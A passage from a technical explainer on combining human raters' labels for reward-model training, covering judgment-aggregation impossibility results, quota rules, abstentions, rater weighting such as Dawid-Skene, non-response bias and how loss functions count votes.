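Raters who are unsure about safety may prefer to leave that label blank, and a developer may be willing to leave some collective labels blank too. In a second paper, *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* (2010), Dokow and Holzman showed that when both kinds of abstention are allowed, the conditions that otherwise force a dictatorship force an oligarchy instead.

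Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, independently proved closely related results. They let raters and the collective result leave labels blank, but both must fill in whatever their other answers imply. For example, a rater who marks "helpful" and "safe" must also mark "acceptable". Under these conditions, only an oligarchy satisfies independence and unanimity for the four-label form, and a label stays blank unless every member of the oligarchy gives the same answer.

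If the rule must be anonymous, the group consists of all raters. If it must settle every label, the group has one member.

Dietrich and List reach the same conclusion for the three-label form only if the rule also treats all labels alike and treats yes and no alike. Without this extra condition, the earlier veto rule is still possible, but it turns every disagreement in the group into a no.

Vague labels lead to the same result. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) treat each way of drawing the line around a vague word such as "bald" as a voter. They prove that if every voter must be able to affect the result at least sometimes, only unanimity satisfies their version of these conditions. Their theorem assumes that for any two statements on the list, the list also includes their negations and the statement that both are true. A form with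 a few labels rarely meets this assumption, but it comes closer as a developer adds combined labels.

### What an oligarchy does to training data

Suppose each member of the group says yes to a label with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The table shows how often they all agree, which settles the label.

| Members of the group | 95% chance of a yes | 80% chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
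| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 86% | 52% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.6% | almost never |

If 100 members each have a 95% chance of saying yes, a dataset of 10,000 labels shrinks to about 60. The remaining labels would mostly come from the most obvious cases, so the reward model would learn little about the contested ones, where feedback is most needed.

A smaller group settles more labels, but only by ignoring more raters. If three of 100 raters form the group, they can approve a response that the other 97 reject. Abstentions reduce the share of labels the group settles, from 86% to 44% if each of the three leaves a label blank 20% of the time.

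The veto rule leaves no label undecided, but with a large group it makes nearly every label a no, so the reward model would learn to penalise responses that nearly everyone liked.

### Changing the definition

One way to avoid these results is to change which evaluations are feasible. Dokow and Holzman's theorem gives a test for whether any non-dictatorial rule exists. A designer can list the feasible evaluations, draw an arrow for each deduction and check whether the arrows connect every answer to every other. If they do, the next step is to check whether applying the odd-number rule to any three feasible evaluations always gives a feasible one.

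For labels with more than two possible answers, a computer can search for a rule. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, cites a result by Szegedy and Xu that limits the search. When the collective answer on each label must be one that some rater gave, a form that has any non-dictatorial rule has one for three raters.

A non-dictatorial rule may still be unfair, because it might let one rater decide half the labels and another decide the rest. Developers usually want to know whether ordinary majority voting works.

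If an odd number of raters answer everything and every conflict involves only two answers, majority voting is always consistent. Any two majorities share at least one rater, so if two answers both win, at least one rater gave both. The three-label form fails because "helpful", "safe" and "not acceptable" conflict only when all three appear together.

If the majority of every three different feasible evaluations on a form is also feasible, majority voting gives a feasible result for any odd number of raters. The three-label form has only four such trios to check, and the majority of one of them, the trio in the first table, is infeasible.

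Testing for consistency is easy for a short form but can become very hard when the labels are long logical formulas. *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments* (Terzopoulou, 2020) cites a proof that deciding whether majority voting is consistent is complete for a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

Graded labels pass the test. Suppose a form asks separately whether a response is at least usable, at least good, and excellent. A yes to one question implies a yes to those before it, so any inconsistent set of answers includes two that contradict each other. Taking the majority answer to each question then gives the median grade.

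The original form also passes if it is changed slightly, so that raters may call a helpful and safe response unacceptable for another reason, such as its tone. An acceptable response must still be helpful and safe, but "helpful, safe and not acceptable" is now feasible, so majority voting can no longer produce a contradiction.

This solves the logical problem, but the developer could misread the result. In the three-rater example, the majority would still call the response helpful, safe and unacceptable, although no rater objected to anything except its helpfulness or safety.

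### Quotas for incomplete forms

Terzopoulou studies rules that set separate thresholds for a yes and a no on each label, and leave the label open if neither side reaches its threshold. A threshold can be a number of votes or a margin over the other side, and it can be fixed or depend on how many raters answered.

A fixed number of votes is the simplest option. Suppose a set of k answers can't all be true, but any k − 1 of them can. A consistent rater gives at most k − 1 of these answers, so n raters together cast at most n(k − 1) votes for them. The answers can't all win if their quotas add up to more than that:

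$$\text{sum of the } k \text{ quotas} > n(k-1)$$

Terzopoulou proves that a rule with fixed quotas is consistent exactly when every such set meets this condition or contains an answer that can never win. In a pool of 100 raters, the quotas for "helpful", "safe" and "not acceptable" must add up to at least 201. Each pair of conflicting answers, such as "acceptable" and "not helpful", needs quotas that add up to at least 101. Here are two sets of quotas that work:

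| Answer | Equal quotas | Cautious quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 67 | 75 |
| Not helpful | 67 | 26 |
| Safe | 67 | 75 |
| Not safe | 67 | 26 |
| Acceptable | 67 | 75 |
| Not acceptable | 67 | 51 |

Suppose that, of 100 raters, 70 call a response helpful, 70 call it safe and 40 call it acceptable, with no abstentions. Under the equal quotas, the response counts as helpful and safe, but "acceptable" is left undecided because only 60 raters said no. Under the cautious quotas, the result is no on all three labels.

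Both results are consistent, and both rules treat raters equally without requiring unanimity. The oligarchy theorem does not apply to them because they may leave a label open even when the other labels imply an answer. With the equal quotas, the response is labeled helpful and safe, but whether it is acceptable remains open. If the developer fills in a yes, that label depends on the votes for the other two, which violates independence, and it contradicts 60 of the 100 raters.

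Fixed quotas need high turnout. Response B from the running example received only 14 verdicts, and a label with that turnout would stay open under either set of quotas. Fixed margins are even more demanding, because equal margins would also have to be 67 votes, which requires a split of at least 84 to 16 if everyone answers.

The obvious alternative is to follow the majority of those who answered, but abstentions can make even the simplest forms inconsistent. Suppose a form has the labels "unsafe" and "acceptable", which can't both be true:

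| | Unsafe | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | blank |
| Rater 2 | no | yes |
| Rater 3 | yes | blank |
| Majority of answers | yes | yes |

The example is Terzopoulou's, with labels added. She proves that this kind of majority voting can return an inconsistent result whenever labels are linked.

Raters 1 and 3 called the response unsafe, which implies that it is not acceptable. If the software fills in that answer for them, "acceptable" loses by two votes to one and the contradiction disappears. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, prove that filling in implied answers always prevents contradictions if every conflict involves only two answers. Everyone who says "unsafe" now also says "not acceptable", and everyone who says "acceptable" also says "not unsafe", so "acceptable" must lose if "unsafe" wins.

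Filling in blanks does not fix the original three-label form. Suppose two raters answer only that a response is helpful, a third answers only that it is safe, and a fourth answers that it is neither helpful nor acceptable. None of these answers implies anything further, so the blanks stay blank. The majority result is helpful by 2 to 1, safe by 1 to 0, and not acceptable by 1 to 0.

Terzopoulova proves that when labels are linked, no rule with fixed margins can guarantee both a consistent result and an answer on every label, apart from trivial rules such as always giving the same answer. Thresholds that depend on turnout can guarantee both, but they can also make the result ignore the votes. In her example, which has an odd number of raters and two conflicting labels, the rule follows the majority if everyone answers both questions, but a single blank makes it return one fixed result.

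### Computing "acceptable" from the other labels

A developer can avoid the contradiction by having raters vote only on "helpful" and "safe". The software then marks a response acceptable if both get a yes. Raters who can't judge safety can still vote on helpfulness.

In the three-rater example, this method accepts a response that two of the three raters would have rejected. The opposite method, which asks raters only whether the response is acceptable, rejects it. But then the developer doesn't learn that raters 2 and 3 had different complaints, or what those complaints were.

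The better choice depends on why raters disagree. Suppose a response is helpful and safe, and each rater answers each question correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. A rater then finds it both helpful and safe only 49% of the time, so a large enough pool that votes only on acceptability will probably reject it. Voting on the two questions separately will probably get both right, and adding raters makes this more likely.

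If raters instead have different standards, the separate votes can produce a verdict that few people share. With 70% support for each label, as few as 40% of raters may accept the response. With three criteria, it can be nobody:

| | Helpful | Safe | Honest | Acceptable on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rater 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
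| Majority | yes | yes | yes | computed as yes |

The software accepts a response that every rater rejects, so computing the final label can violate unanimity. This can't happen with only two criteria, because two majorities always share a rater. With three, the developer can prevent it by requiring a yes from more than two-thirds of the raters on each criterion, because at least one rater must then have said yes to all three. This guarantee is weak, so for dangerous topics a developer might set a much higher quota for "safe" alone.

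Asking a sample of raters for their overall verdict is also a useful check on the computed one. If the two often differ, either the definition leaves out something that raters care about or their objections are spread over different criteria.

### Forms that make raters spread their labels

Some restrictions come from the form and have nothing to do with the meaning of the labels. To stop raters from approving everything, a developer might require each of them to mark at least one response good and at least one bad. Three raters can then produce this result:

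| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | good | good | bad |
| Rater 2 | good | bad | good |
| Rater 3 | bad | good | good |
| Majority | good | good | good |

Each rater used both categories, but majority voting left one empty. This is harmless if the developer only wants to know which responses are good, but it is a problem if each prompt needs both a good response and a bad one, as in training methods that require a preferred and a rejected answer.

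Maniquet and Mongin proved in 2016 that, with at least three categories and at least as many responses, only a dictatorship satisfies independence and unanimity if both the raters and the result must use every category. Cailloux and colleagues extended this in 2024 to two categories and three or more responses. They also replaced unanimity with a weaker condition, that the rule can place any response in any category. (One rater's ballot then still determines the result, possibly with the categories renamed.)

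The exception is the case with two responses and two categories. Marking one response good and the other bad amounts to an ordinary pairwise comparison, so with an odd number of raters the majority always labels one response good and the other bad.

A developer might accept an occasional empty category. If three raters each pick one of the six permitted ballots for the form above at random, majority voting leaves a category empty 5.6% of the time. Hiring more raters makes this slightly more common, and the rate rises to about 8.8% with a very large pool.

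Filmus (2026) proved that no independent rule can make such failures arbitrarily rare without coming close to a dictatorship or nearly ignoring the votes on some response. The theorem covers every case with at least two categories and at least as many responses, except the case of two categories and two responses. It assumes that raters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution. That distribution must give every permitted ballot a positive probability and treat the categories alike.

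More precisely, for any small tolerance ε there is a failure rate δ > 0, which does not depend on the number of raters, with the following property. Suppose that when votes are random, the rule leaves a category empty with probability at most δ, and no response has probability 1 − ε or more of landing in any one category. Then one rater's votes match the result on each response with probability at least 1 − ε, again after a possible renaming of the categories.

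The same-category condition excludes rules that ignore votes to ensure that every category is filled. For example, a developer could always mark the first response good and the second bad, and let raters decide only the third.

Leaving contested responses unclassified doesn't restore majority rule either. Dietrich and List considered this for two categories and at least three objects, and again found only oligarchies. (If all responses but one are good, the last must still be bad, and vice versa.)

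Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026), in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, have each rater choose one category but let the result place a response in several. They require every category in the result to have a supporter whose ballot would have secured it however the others voted. The only rule that satisfies this requirement together with independence and anonymity places a response in every category that at least one rater chose.

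That rule could suit topic tags, since a response can be about both medicine and law, but it works badly for verdicts. If each of 100 raters independently has a 5% chance of marking a response bad, the response gets the label "bad" 99.4% of the time, usually alongside "good".

A similar difficulty arises when raters sort responses into unnamed groups. Suppose a developer who wants to remove duplicates asks raters which responses make the same point. One rater groups A, B and C together, a second groups only A and B, and a third groups only B and C. Majorities then group A with B and B with C but separate A from C. Filmus (2026) cites earlier proofs that deciding each pair independently, while respecting unanimous judgments, again leads to an oligarchy, which groups two responses only if all its members do.

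The simplest solution for verdicts is to allow empty categories, both in each rater's labels and in the pooled results. A rater who likes all three responses can then approve all three, and a prompt with no bad response supplies no rejected answer. If one response must be labelled "bad", the label only means "worse than the others on this screen", and a model trained on it as an absolute judgement would learn to avoid good answers.

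If every prompt must have a pair, the developer can give up independence and compare the responses with one another. The response with the highest net score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer, even if most raters approved both. This produces a pair without a dictator whenever the scores differ, but the pair shows only which response raters liked more.

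## Weighting raters and allowing for missing votes

A developer who chooses responses by net score weights every rater equally and ignores abstentions. If each response really is good or bad, and raters disagree only because some make mistakes, the developer can work out when this method is best.

### From votes to probabilities

Suppose every rater who votes is right with probability p, whether the response is good or bad, and raters' errors are independent. Suppose also that half of all responses are good and that raters abstain equally often on good and bad ones.

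A good response then gets each approval with probability p and each rejection with probability 1 − p. For a bad response, the two probabilities swap. So each approval multiplies the odds that the response is good by p/(1 − p), each rejection divides them by the same number, and an abstention leaves them unchanged. Starting from even odds, this gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = (\text{approvals} - \text{rejections}) \times \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

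The first factor is the net score. If p is 0.6, each net approval multiplies the odds by 1.5:

| Response | Net score | Log-odds | Odds of being good | Probability of being good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8.11 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |
| B | 10 | 4.05 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| C | 6 | 2.43 | 11 to 1 | 91.9% |

Each approval cancels one rejection, so the approval ratio has no effect and B's 12 to 2 is exactly as much evidence as 55 to 45. The probabilities also don't measure quality, so A may be more likely to be good than B without being better.

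But the ratio is evidence about p. If B is good and its raters are right 60% of the time, a split of 12 to 2 or better has only a 4% chance. The 14 people who judged this technical answer may have known more than the average rater. If they are right more than 69% of the time and A's raters only 60%, B ranks above A. But if B's raters were merely lenient, the formula does not apply, because lenient raters are not equally accurate on good and bad responses.

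### The same formula in policy shaping

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues used this formula to train agents on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated teacher labelled the agent's moves "right" or "wrong", and the agent calculated the probability that a move was right from the difference between the counts of the two labels. Other methods turned each label into a reward whose size the researchers had to tune by hand.

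Griffith and colleagues varied how often the teacher gave feedback and how often it was correct. The formula produced the largest gain in six of the eight combinations of game and feedback quality. The best reward-based method did better in one of the other two, Pac-Man with feedback on half of the moves and 80% accuracy.

If all raters are equally accurate, any estimate of p above 50% puts the responses in the same order. The estimate matters when votes are combined with other evidence, such as the agent's own experience of the game. With a true accuracy of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.55, each vote counts for about a seventh of what it should, and the agents learned barely faster than without feedback. An estimate of 1.0 helped in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare.

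Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people and set p at 0.7. On one board, the average score was 354 without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with human teachers. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong, while the human teachers approved several ways of winning.

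The human teachers were silent 30% of the time. The agent learned faster if it treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told teachers that silence would count as criticism. However, the moves in the videos were better than random, so labelling all of them "good" also worked better than labelling all of them "bad". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from what teachers meant by their silence.

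If abstentions do carry information, they can outweigh the votes. Suppose raters abstain on 70% of good technical answers and 85% of bad ones. B's 86 abstentions out of 100 are then much more typical of a bad answer, and the probability that B is good falls from 98% to 5%.

### Raters with different accuracies

If some raters are more accurate than others, each vote should change the log-odds by an amount that depends on the rater's accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), according to Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). The weighted sum of the votes is then the log-odds that the response is good, so its sign gives the more probable verdict. The proof assumes independent errors, even prior odds and known accuracies.

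| Accuracy | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −2.20 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

One rater who is 90% accurate outweighs five raters who are each 60% accurate, but not six. A rater who is right only 10% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, because the developer can reverse the less accurate rater's votes.

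Adding a rater doesn't always improve accuracy. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the example of two raters who are both better than chance. Whenever they disagree, the rule follows the more accurate one, so the pair is right exactly as often as that rater alone.

In practice, developers have to estimate accuracies, for example with test questions whose answers they know. A rater who gets five out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, which five correct answers don't justify. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For short tests, they analyse a cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight never exceeds 0.5, so it can't take full advantage of one outstanding rater.

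They also propose a Bayesian method that starts from a prior distribution over accuracies. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, this amounts to adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one. A score of five out of five then becomes six out of seven, which gives a weight of 1.79.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Often there are no test questions with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the true facts. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together. Here is a small example with three raters and six responses:

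| Number of responses | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | + | + | − |
| 1 | + | + | + |
| 2 | − | − | + |
| 1 | − | − | − |

The procedure goes like this:

1. Make a first guess at each response's probability of being good, such as its approval share. The two responses in the first row start at 67%.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from these guesses. The six probabilities add up to 3, so the expected number of good responses is 3. The responses that rater 1 approved account for 2.33 of these, so rater 1 approves an estimated 78% of good responses. The figure is also 78% for rater 2, but only 56% for rater 3. In this example, the raters' accuracies on bad responses happen to be the same.
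3. Recalculate each response's probability of being good with the new accuracies. The two responses in the first row rise from 67% to 91%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. After one more round, raters 1 and 2 are at 92% and rater 3 is at 37%. They eventually settle at 100% and 33%.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The version for yes/no votes in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts from random rater accuracies between 50% and 100% instead of approval shares. Starting above 50% matters because the votes would fit equally well if every good response were bad and every accurate rater were inaccurate.

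The method can correct for leniency because it estimates how often each rater approves good responses and how often they approve bad ones. If a rater approves 90% of good responses but also half of the bad ones, their approval adds only 0.59 to the log-odds that a response is good, whereas their rejection subtracts 1.61.

It can also handle missing votes. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) describes a version that calculates each response's probability using only the raters who labelled it. This is reasonable if the missing votes are unrelated to the answer. Otherwise, a developer could treat "abstain" as a third label and estimate how often each rater uses it on good and bad responses, but this requires more votes per rater.

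In the example, the procedure treated raters 1 and 2 as reliable because they agreed, without checking whether they were right. If they had learned the same wrong rule in training, they would still have ended up at 100%. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the method's key assumption is that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. It adds that the solution's quality is hard to characterise in general, because the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

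*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared three methods on simulated labels. Two of the twelve raters were adversarial, and raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three raters per item, majority voting and a single reliability weight per rater both recovered 79.4% of the true labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%.

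In a separate test without adversarial raters, where errors were equally common on positive and negative cases, the advantage of Dawid and Skene's method shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Reliability weighting performed almost the same as majority voting in this test. With three raters, weights can reverse a 2-to-1 result only if the outvoted rater's weight exceeds the other two weights combined, so unequal weights often leave the result unchanged.

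### Weights and equal treatment

Weighting violates anonymity because it matters who casts each vote. When a developer estimates the weights from the votes, the rule also violates independence, because a rater's votes on other responses affect the weight of their vote on this one.

Singleton and Booth (2022) describe the circularity behind such methods in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*. How believable a claim is depends on how trustworthy its sources are, which in turn depends on how believable their claims are. If there is a truth to discover, this circularity can be useful, and it is reasonable to give up anonymity for better answers.

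Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy is much harder to justify if they have different values. Suppose 60 raters always approve blunt answers and reject gentle ones, while the other 40 do the opposite. Dawid and Skene's procedure, started from approval shares, gives the 60 an accuracy of 100% and the 40 an accuracy of 0%. The 40 then have negative weights, so their approval counts against a response, whereas in a simple majority vote they would only lose.

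Removing supposedly unreliable raters can have a similar effect. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested spam filters on subjective tasks and found that they often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Most spammers had label distributions similar to those of real raters, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so filters that look for random or unusual answers target the wrong people.

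There may be no clear line between good and bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings, inconsistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate clusters of consistent and inconsistent ones.

Developers can reduce the danger by measuring raters' accuracy only on questions with checkable answers, and applying the resulting weights only to questions of the same kind. A rater who is good at spotting bugs in code deserves extra weight on other code, but not on questions about how blunt an answer should be.

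For questions of value, a developer may still want unequal weights, for example to give more influence to the people a type of speech targets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes *jury learning*, in which a system models every rater and lets its operator openly set the weight of each demographic group. Choosing these weights is a political decision, and it doesn't require treating the outvoted groups' ratings as mistakes.

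### When approvers and rejecters vote at different rates

All of these methods can fail if people's opinions affect whether they vote. Suppose 60 of 100 raters approve of a response and 40 reject it, but only 20% of the approvers and 40% of the rejecters vote. The developer sees 12 approvals and 16 rejections. With p at 0.6, the formula gives a 16% probability that the response is good, whereas all 100 votes would have given 99.97%.

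More raters wouldn't help, since a pool of 10,000 would produce about 1,200 approvals and 1,600 rejections. With this split of opinion, the majority reverses whenever rejecters are more than 1.5 times as likely to vote as approvers.

*Reweighting* divides each count by its reporting rate. Here, 12/0.2 gives 60 approvals and 16/0.4 gives 40 rejections. But the developer needs to know both rates and can't work them out from the tally.

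Sometimes the developer can observe a related rate, such as how often each group of raters votes, and use it to correct for missing votes. Suppose 40 of the 100 raters are casual users, who vote 10% of the time, and 60 are regular users, who vote 40% of the time. The casual users cast 4 approvals and no rejections, and the regular users cast 8 approvals and 16 rejections. The developer knows how many people in each group saw the response, so they can calculate these voting rates and weight each casual vote by 10 and each regular vote by 2.5. This gives 60 approvals and 40 rejections, the correct totals.

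The correction works only if approvers and rejecters within each group are equally likely to vote. It also gives 4 people's votes the weight of 40, so a single unusual vote would change the result by 10.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies a related idea to signals such as a user copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still like it, and some users leave more signals than others. The method sorts examples into hidden groups to account for both problems when training the reward model. It assumes that every recorded signal expresses approval, which isn't true of accidental clicks.

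*Imputation* fills in the missing votes with predictions. The simplest version would divide the 72 abstainers in the same proportion as the votes cast, giving 43 approvals and 57 rejections, which doesn't correct the error. Predictions based on the type of user would again give 60 to 40. More elaborate methods predict a missing vote from people who voted similarly on other responses. They assume that people who voted alike on those responses would also vote alike on this one, and that people who skipped it would have voted like similar people who didn't.

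A small follow-up survey requires fewer assumptions about the missing votes. Of the 72 abstainers, 48 approve of the response and 24 reject it. If the developer asks a random quarter of them, the expected result is 12 approvals and 6 rejections. Multiplying these by four and adding the original votes gives 60 approvals and 40 rejections. This method requires everyone in the sample to answer honestly.

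*Worst-case bounds* avoid assumptions about who voted. If all 72 abstainers reject the response, its approval share is 12%, and if they all approve it, the share is 84%. This range includes the true share of 60% but is too wide to be useful. The modest assumption that neither side is more than twice as likely to vote as the other narrows it to between 27% and 60%.

In the running example, the bounds are 50% to 70% for A, 12% to 98% for B and 52% to 54% for C. Only C is certain to have the approval of more than half the raters. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound guards against the worst case, but it counts every abstention as a rejection, so it favours widely judged responses over well-liked ones.

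### Raters who are unsure

Some people abstain because they haven't had time to work out what they think. Alouf-Heffetz, Bulteau and colleagues (2022), in *Better Collective Decisions via Uncertainty Reduction*, model this with a village voting on wind turbines. Forty percent of the residents are certain they approve and 30% are certain they disapprove. The other 30% are unsure because they like wind power but worry about the danger to a rare bird. Scientists consider this danger unlikely, so these residents would approve if well informed.

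In the model, each voter has a correct choice on every issue, the one they would make after studying it. Voters who are certain choose correctly, but unsure voters may vote either way. An issue is *safe* if the choice most voters would make after studying it wins however the unsure voters vote. Although 70% of voters would support the turbines after studying the issue, up to 60% might vote against them, so the issue is not safe.

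Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues study three remedies. Educating just over a third of the unsure residents would create a certain majority. Excluding just over two-thirds of them would also work, because the remaining unsure votes could not close the gap between 40 and 30. Unsure voters could also delegate their votes to people who are certain about more issues and have no known disagreement with them.

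An abstain button resembles the second remedy, because unsure raters drop out of the count. It gives the right result for the turbines. But if the unsure 30% would have disapproved after studying the issue, the turbines would still win by 40 to 30, even though 60% of informed opinion would be against them. For response B, the developer would do better to explain the technical background to some of the 86 abstainers and ask them again.

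Checking whether an issue is safe is easy, but Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues prove that with many issues, choosing the best people to educate or exclude, or the best delegations, is NP-hard. These problems become manageable when there are few voters or few issues.

### Representing groups when most votes are missing

Developers sometimes want to select several responses, such as a varied set of good answers to train on. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem on Polis, where people agree or disagree with one another's comments. In a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, the average participant voted on fewer than 11 of the 197 comments.

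Picking the most popular comments can shut out large minorities. If 51% of people approve one set of comments and 49% approve another, every winner may come from the first set. *Justified representation* is a minimal protection against this. It requires that, with n voters and k comments to select, any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same comment includes someone who approves a selected comment.

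Justified representation gives weak protection. In an example from Lackner and Skowron, 66 of 100 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Selecting a, b and c leaves 34 voters with no candidate they approve, but justified representation permits it because the 33 who approve d are just short of a third of the voters.

Even this much is hard to guarantee when votes are missing. Suppose half of the participants approve only comment 1, the other half approve only comments 2 and 3, and the platform must select two comments. It has to include comment 1, or the first half will have no comment they approve, but all three comments have 50% approval. Unless somebody votes on at least two of the three, the platform can't distinguish comment 1 from the others.

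A platform that assigns comments to participants in advance can't target the pairs that matter, and 197 comments form 19,306 pairs. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some larger selections, the required number of participants grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the comments would then require about 2,000 times as many participants.

They avoid this by using earlier votes to decide what to show next. Their algorithm keeps a provisional selection and shows it to new participants together with some other comments. It scores a selection by giving each voter one point for the first selected comment they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on. It swaps in comments that raise the score, which favours people who approve few of the comments already selected. The number of participants it needs grows only slightly faster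 than the number of comments.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 13 Polis discussions, imputing the missing votes so that they could simulate participants who each voted on 20 comments. In 83% of cases, the more efficient version of the algorithm passed a test that guarantees justified representation. Picking the most-approved comments failed this test in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. Both figures are rough, because a selection can fail the test and still be representative, and imputed votes may be more regular than real ones.

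Such a platform also has missing votes, but for a known reason. If people vote on everything they see, the gaps depend on what the software showed them, not on their hidden opinions.

After collecting the votes, the developer can check whether the missing ones could affect how fairly a selection represents the raters. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) studies how to determine whether a given selection provides justified representation under at least one way of filling in the missing votes, or under every way. In one of its models, a computer can answer both questions efficiently.

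### Finer grades and better predictions

Weighting raters by how well their answers predict other people's answers avoids assuming that one answer is correct. Kagrecha and colleagues tested this with 1,020 questions on social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics with their family. Thirty-nine crowdworkers from Thailand answered every question on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers used answers from some members of a group of 20 to predict the distribution of answers among the 19 participants outside that group.

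They compared two methods. One moved the distribution of the available answers towards the typical distribution across questions. The other trained a small neural network, which could learn how each rater's answers related to the second group's.

With only positive and negative answers, the network needed about 17 raters to match the simple method with 18. On a five-point scale it needed 44% fewer raters, and on the full 11-point scale 54% fewer. The simple method estimates the share of people at or below each grade by counting raters on either side of it, so it ignores how far their answers are from that grade. But a −1 instead of a −5 from a usually harsh rater suggests that other people's answers will be fairly positive.

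Kagrecha and colleagues created the binary data by randomly turning each neutral answer into a positive or negative one, which added noise that a real two-button form might not have. They did not test a three-point scale, so the benefit for approvals, rejections and neutral votes is unknown.

When they repeated the comparison with loss functions similar to those used for reward models, the savings were 36% on the 11-point scale and 29% on the five-point scale. The total saving is smaller because the network needs extra answers for training. In their example with 10,000 questions, the simple method uses 20 raters per question, or 200,000 answers. The network uses 14 per question plus 20 extra raters on 1,000 questions, or 160,000 answers, a saving of 20%.

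This calculation assumes that the same raters answer every question. If only a few answers are missing, Kagrecha and colleagues suggest giving the network a record of which raters responded. If many are missing, the network may also need information about the questions and the raters, and more training data. Its predictions are also only as representative as the second group, which had 19 people in this study.

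## Turning the votes into a training loss

The reward model learns through a loss function, however the developer weights raters and handles missing votes. If the developer trains it on individual votes instead of a pooled result, the loss function also determines how those votes are counted.

### One score per response

The effect is easiest to see if each response has a *free score*, a number that training can change without affecting any other response.

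Cross-entropy is the usual loss for yes/no labels. It turns a score s into a predicted probability of approval, P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then adds −ln P for each approval and −ln(1 − P) for each rejection. If abstentions add nothing, the total is smallest when P equals the approval ratio, so the best score is

$$s = \ln\frac{\text{approvals}}{\text{rejections}}$$

This ranks responses by approval ratio. A developer could instead treat the votes as the numbers +1, 0 and −1 and use squared error, which adds (vote − s)² for every ballot. The best score is then the average vote:

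$$s = \frac{\text{approvals} - \text{rejections}}{\text{number of raters}}$$

With the same number of raters for each response, this ranks by net score.

A third option is to replace all the votes on a response with one majority label, good or bad, and apply cross-entropy to that label. Only the sign of the net score then matters. A, B and C in the running example all get the label "good", so training pushes all three scores up equally.

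| Loss | Abstentions | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | dropped | 0.51 | 1.79 | 0.12 | B |
| Cross-entropy | half approval, half rejection | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 | A |
| Squared error | dropped | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.06 | B |
| Squared error | scored 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | A |
| Cross-entropy on the majority label | not used | rises without limit | rises without limit | rises without limit | tie |

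In the first four rows, the order depends on how abstentions are treated, and the loss changes only the size of the gaps. The gaps still matter because the optimiser responds to their size. A leads B by 0.20 in the second row and 0.10 in the fourth.

Ordinary training choices can also change the rule. Developers often add a penalty that keeps scores small, for example λs²/2 for each response. Under cross-entropy with abstentions dropped, a very strong penalty makes the best score approximately

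$$s \approx \frac{\text{approvals} - \text{rejections}}{2\lambda}$$

So the ranking shifts from approval ratio to net score as λ grows. In the running example, A overtakes B when λ reaches about 13. Stopping early has a similar effect, because the first training step from a score of zero changes each score in proportion to its net score. (Both results assume that the developer adds up the loss over votes and does not average it within each response.)

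### From ballots to comparisons

A developer with a standard pairwise pipeline first has to convert the ballots into comparisons. If a rater votes + on A and 0 on B, that counts as a preference for A, and if the rater gives both the same vote, that counts as a tie.

As explained earlier, Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for free scores, which here assumes equally many labels for every pair:

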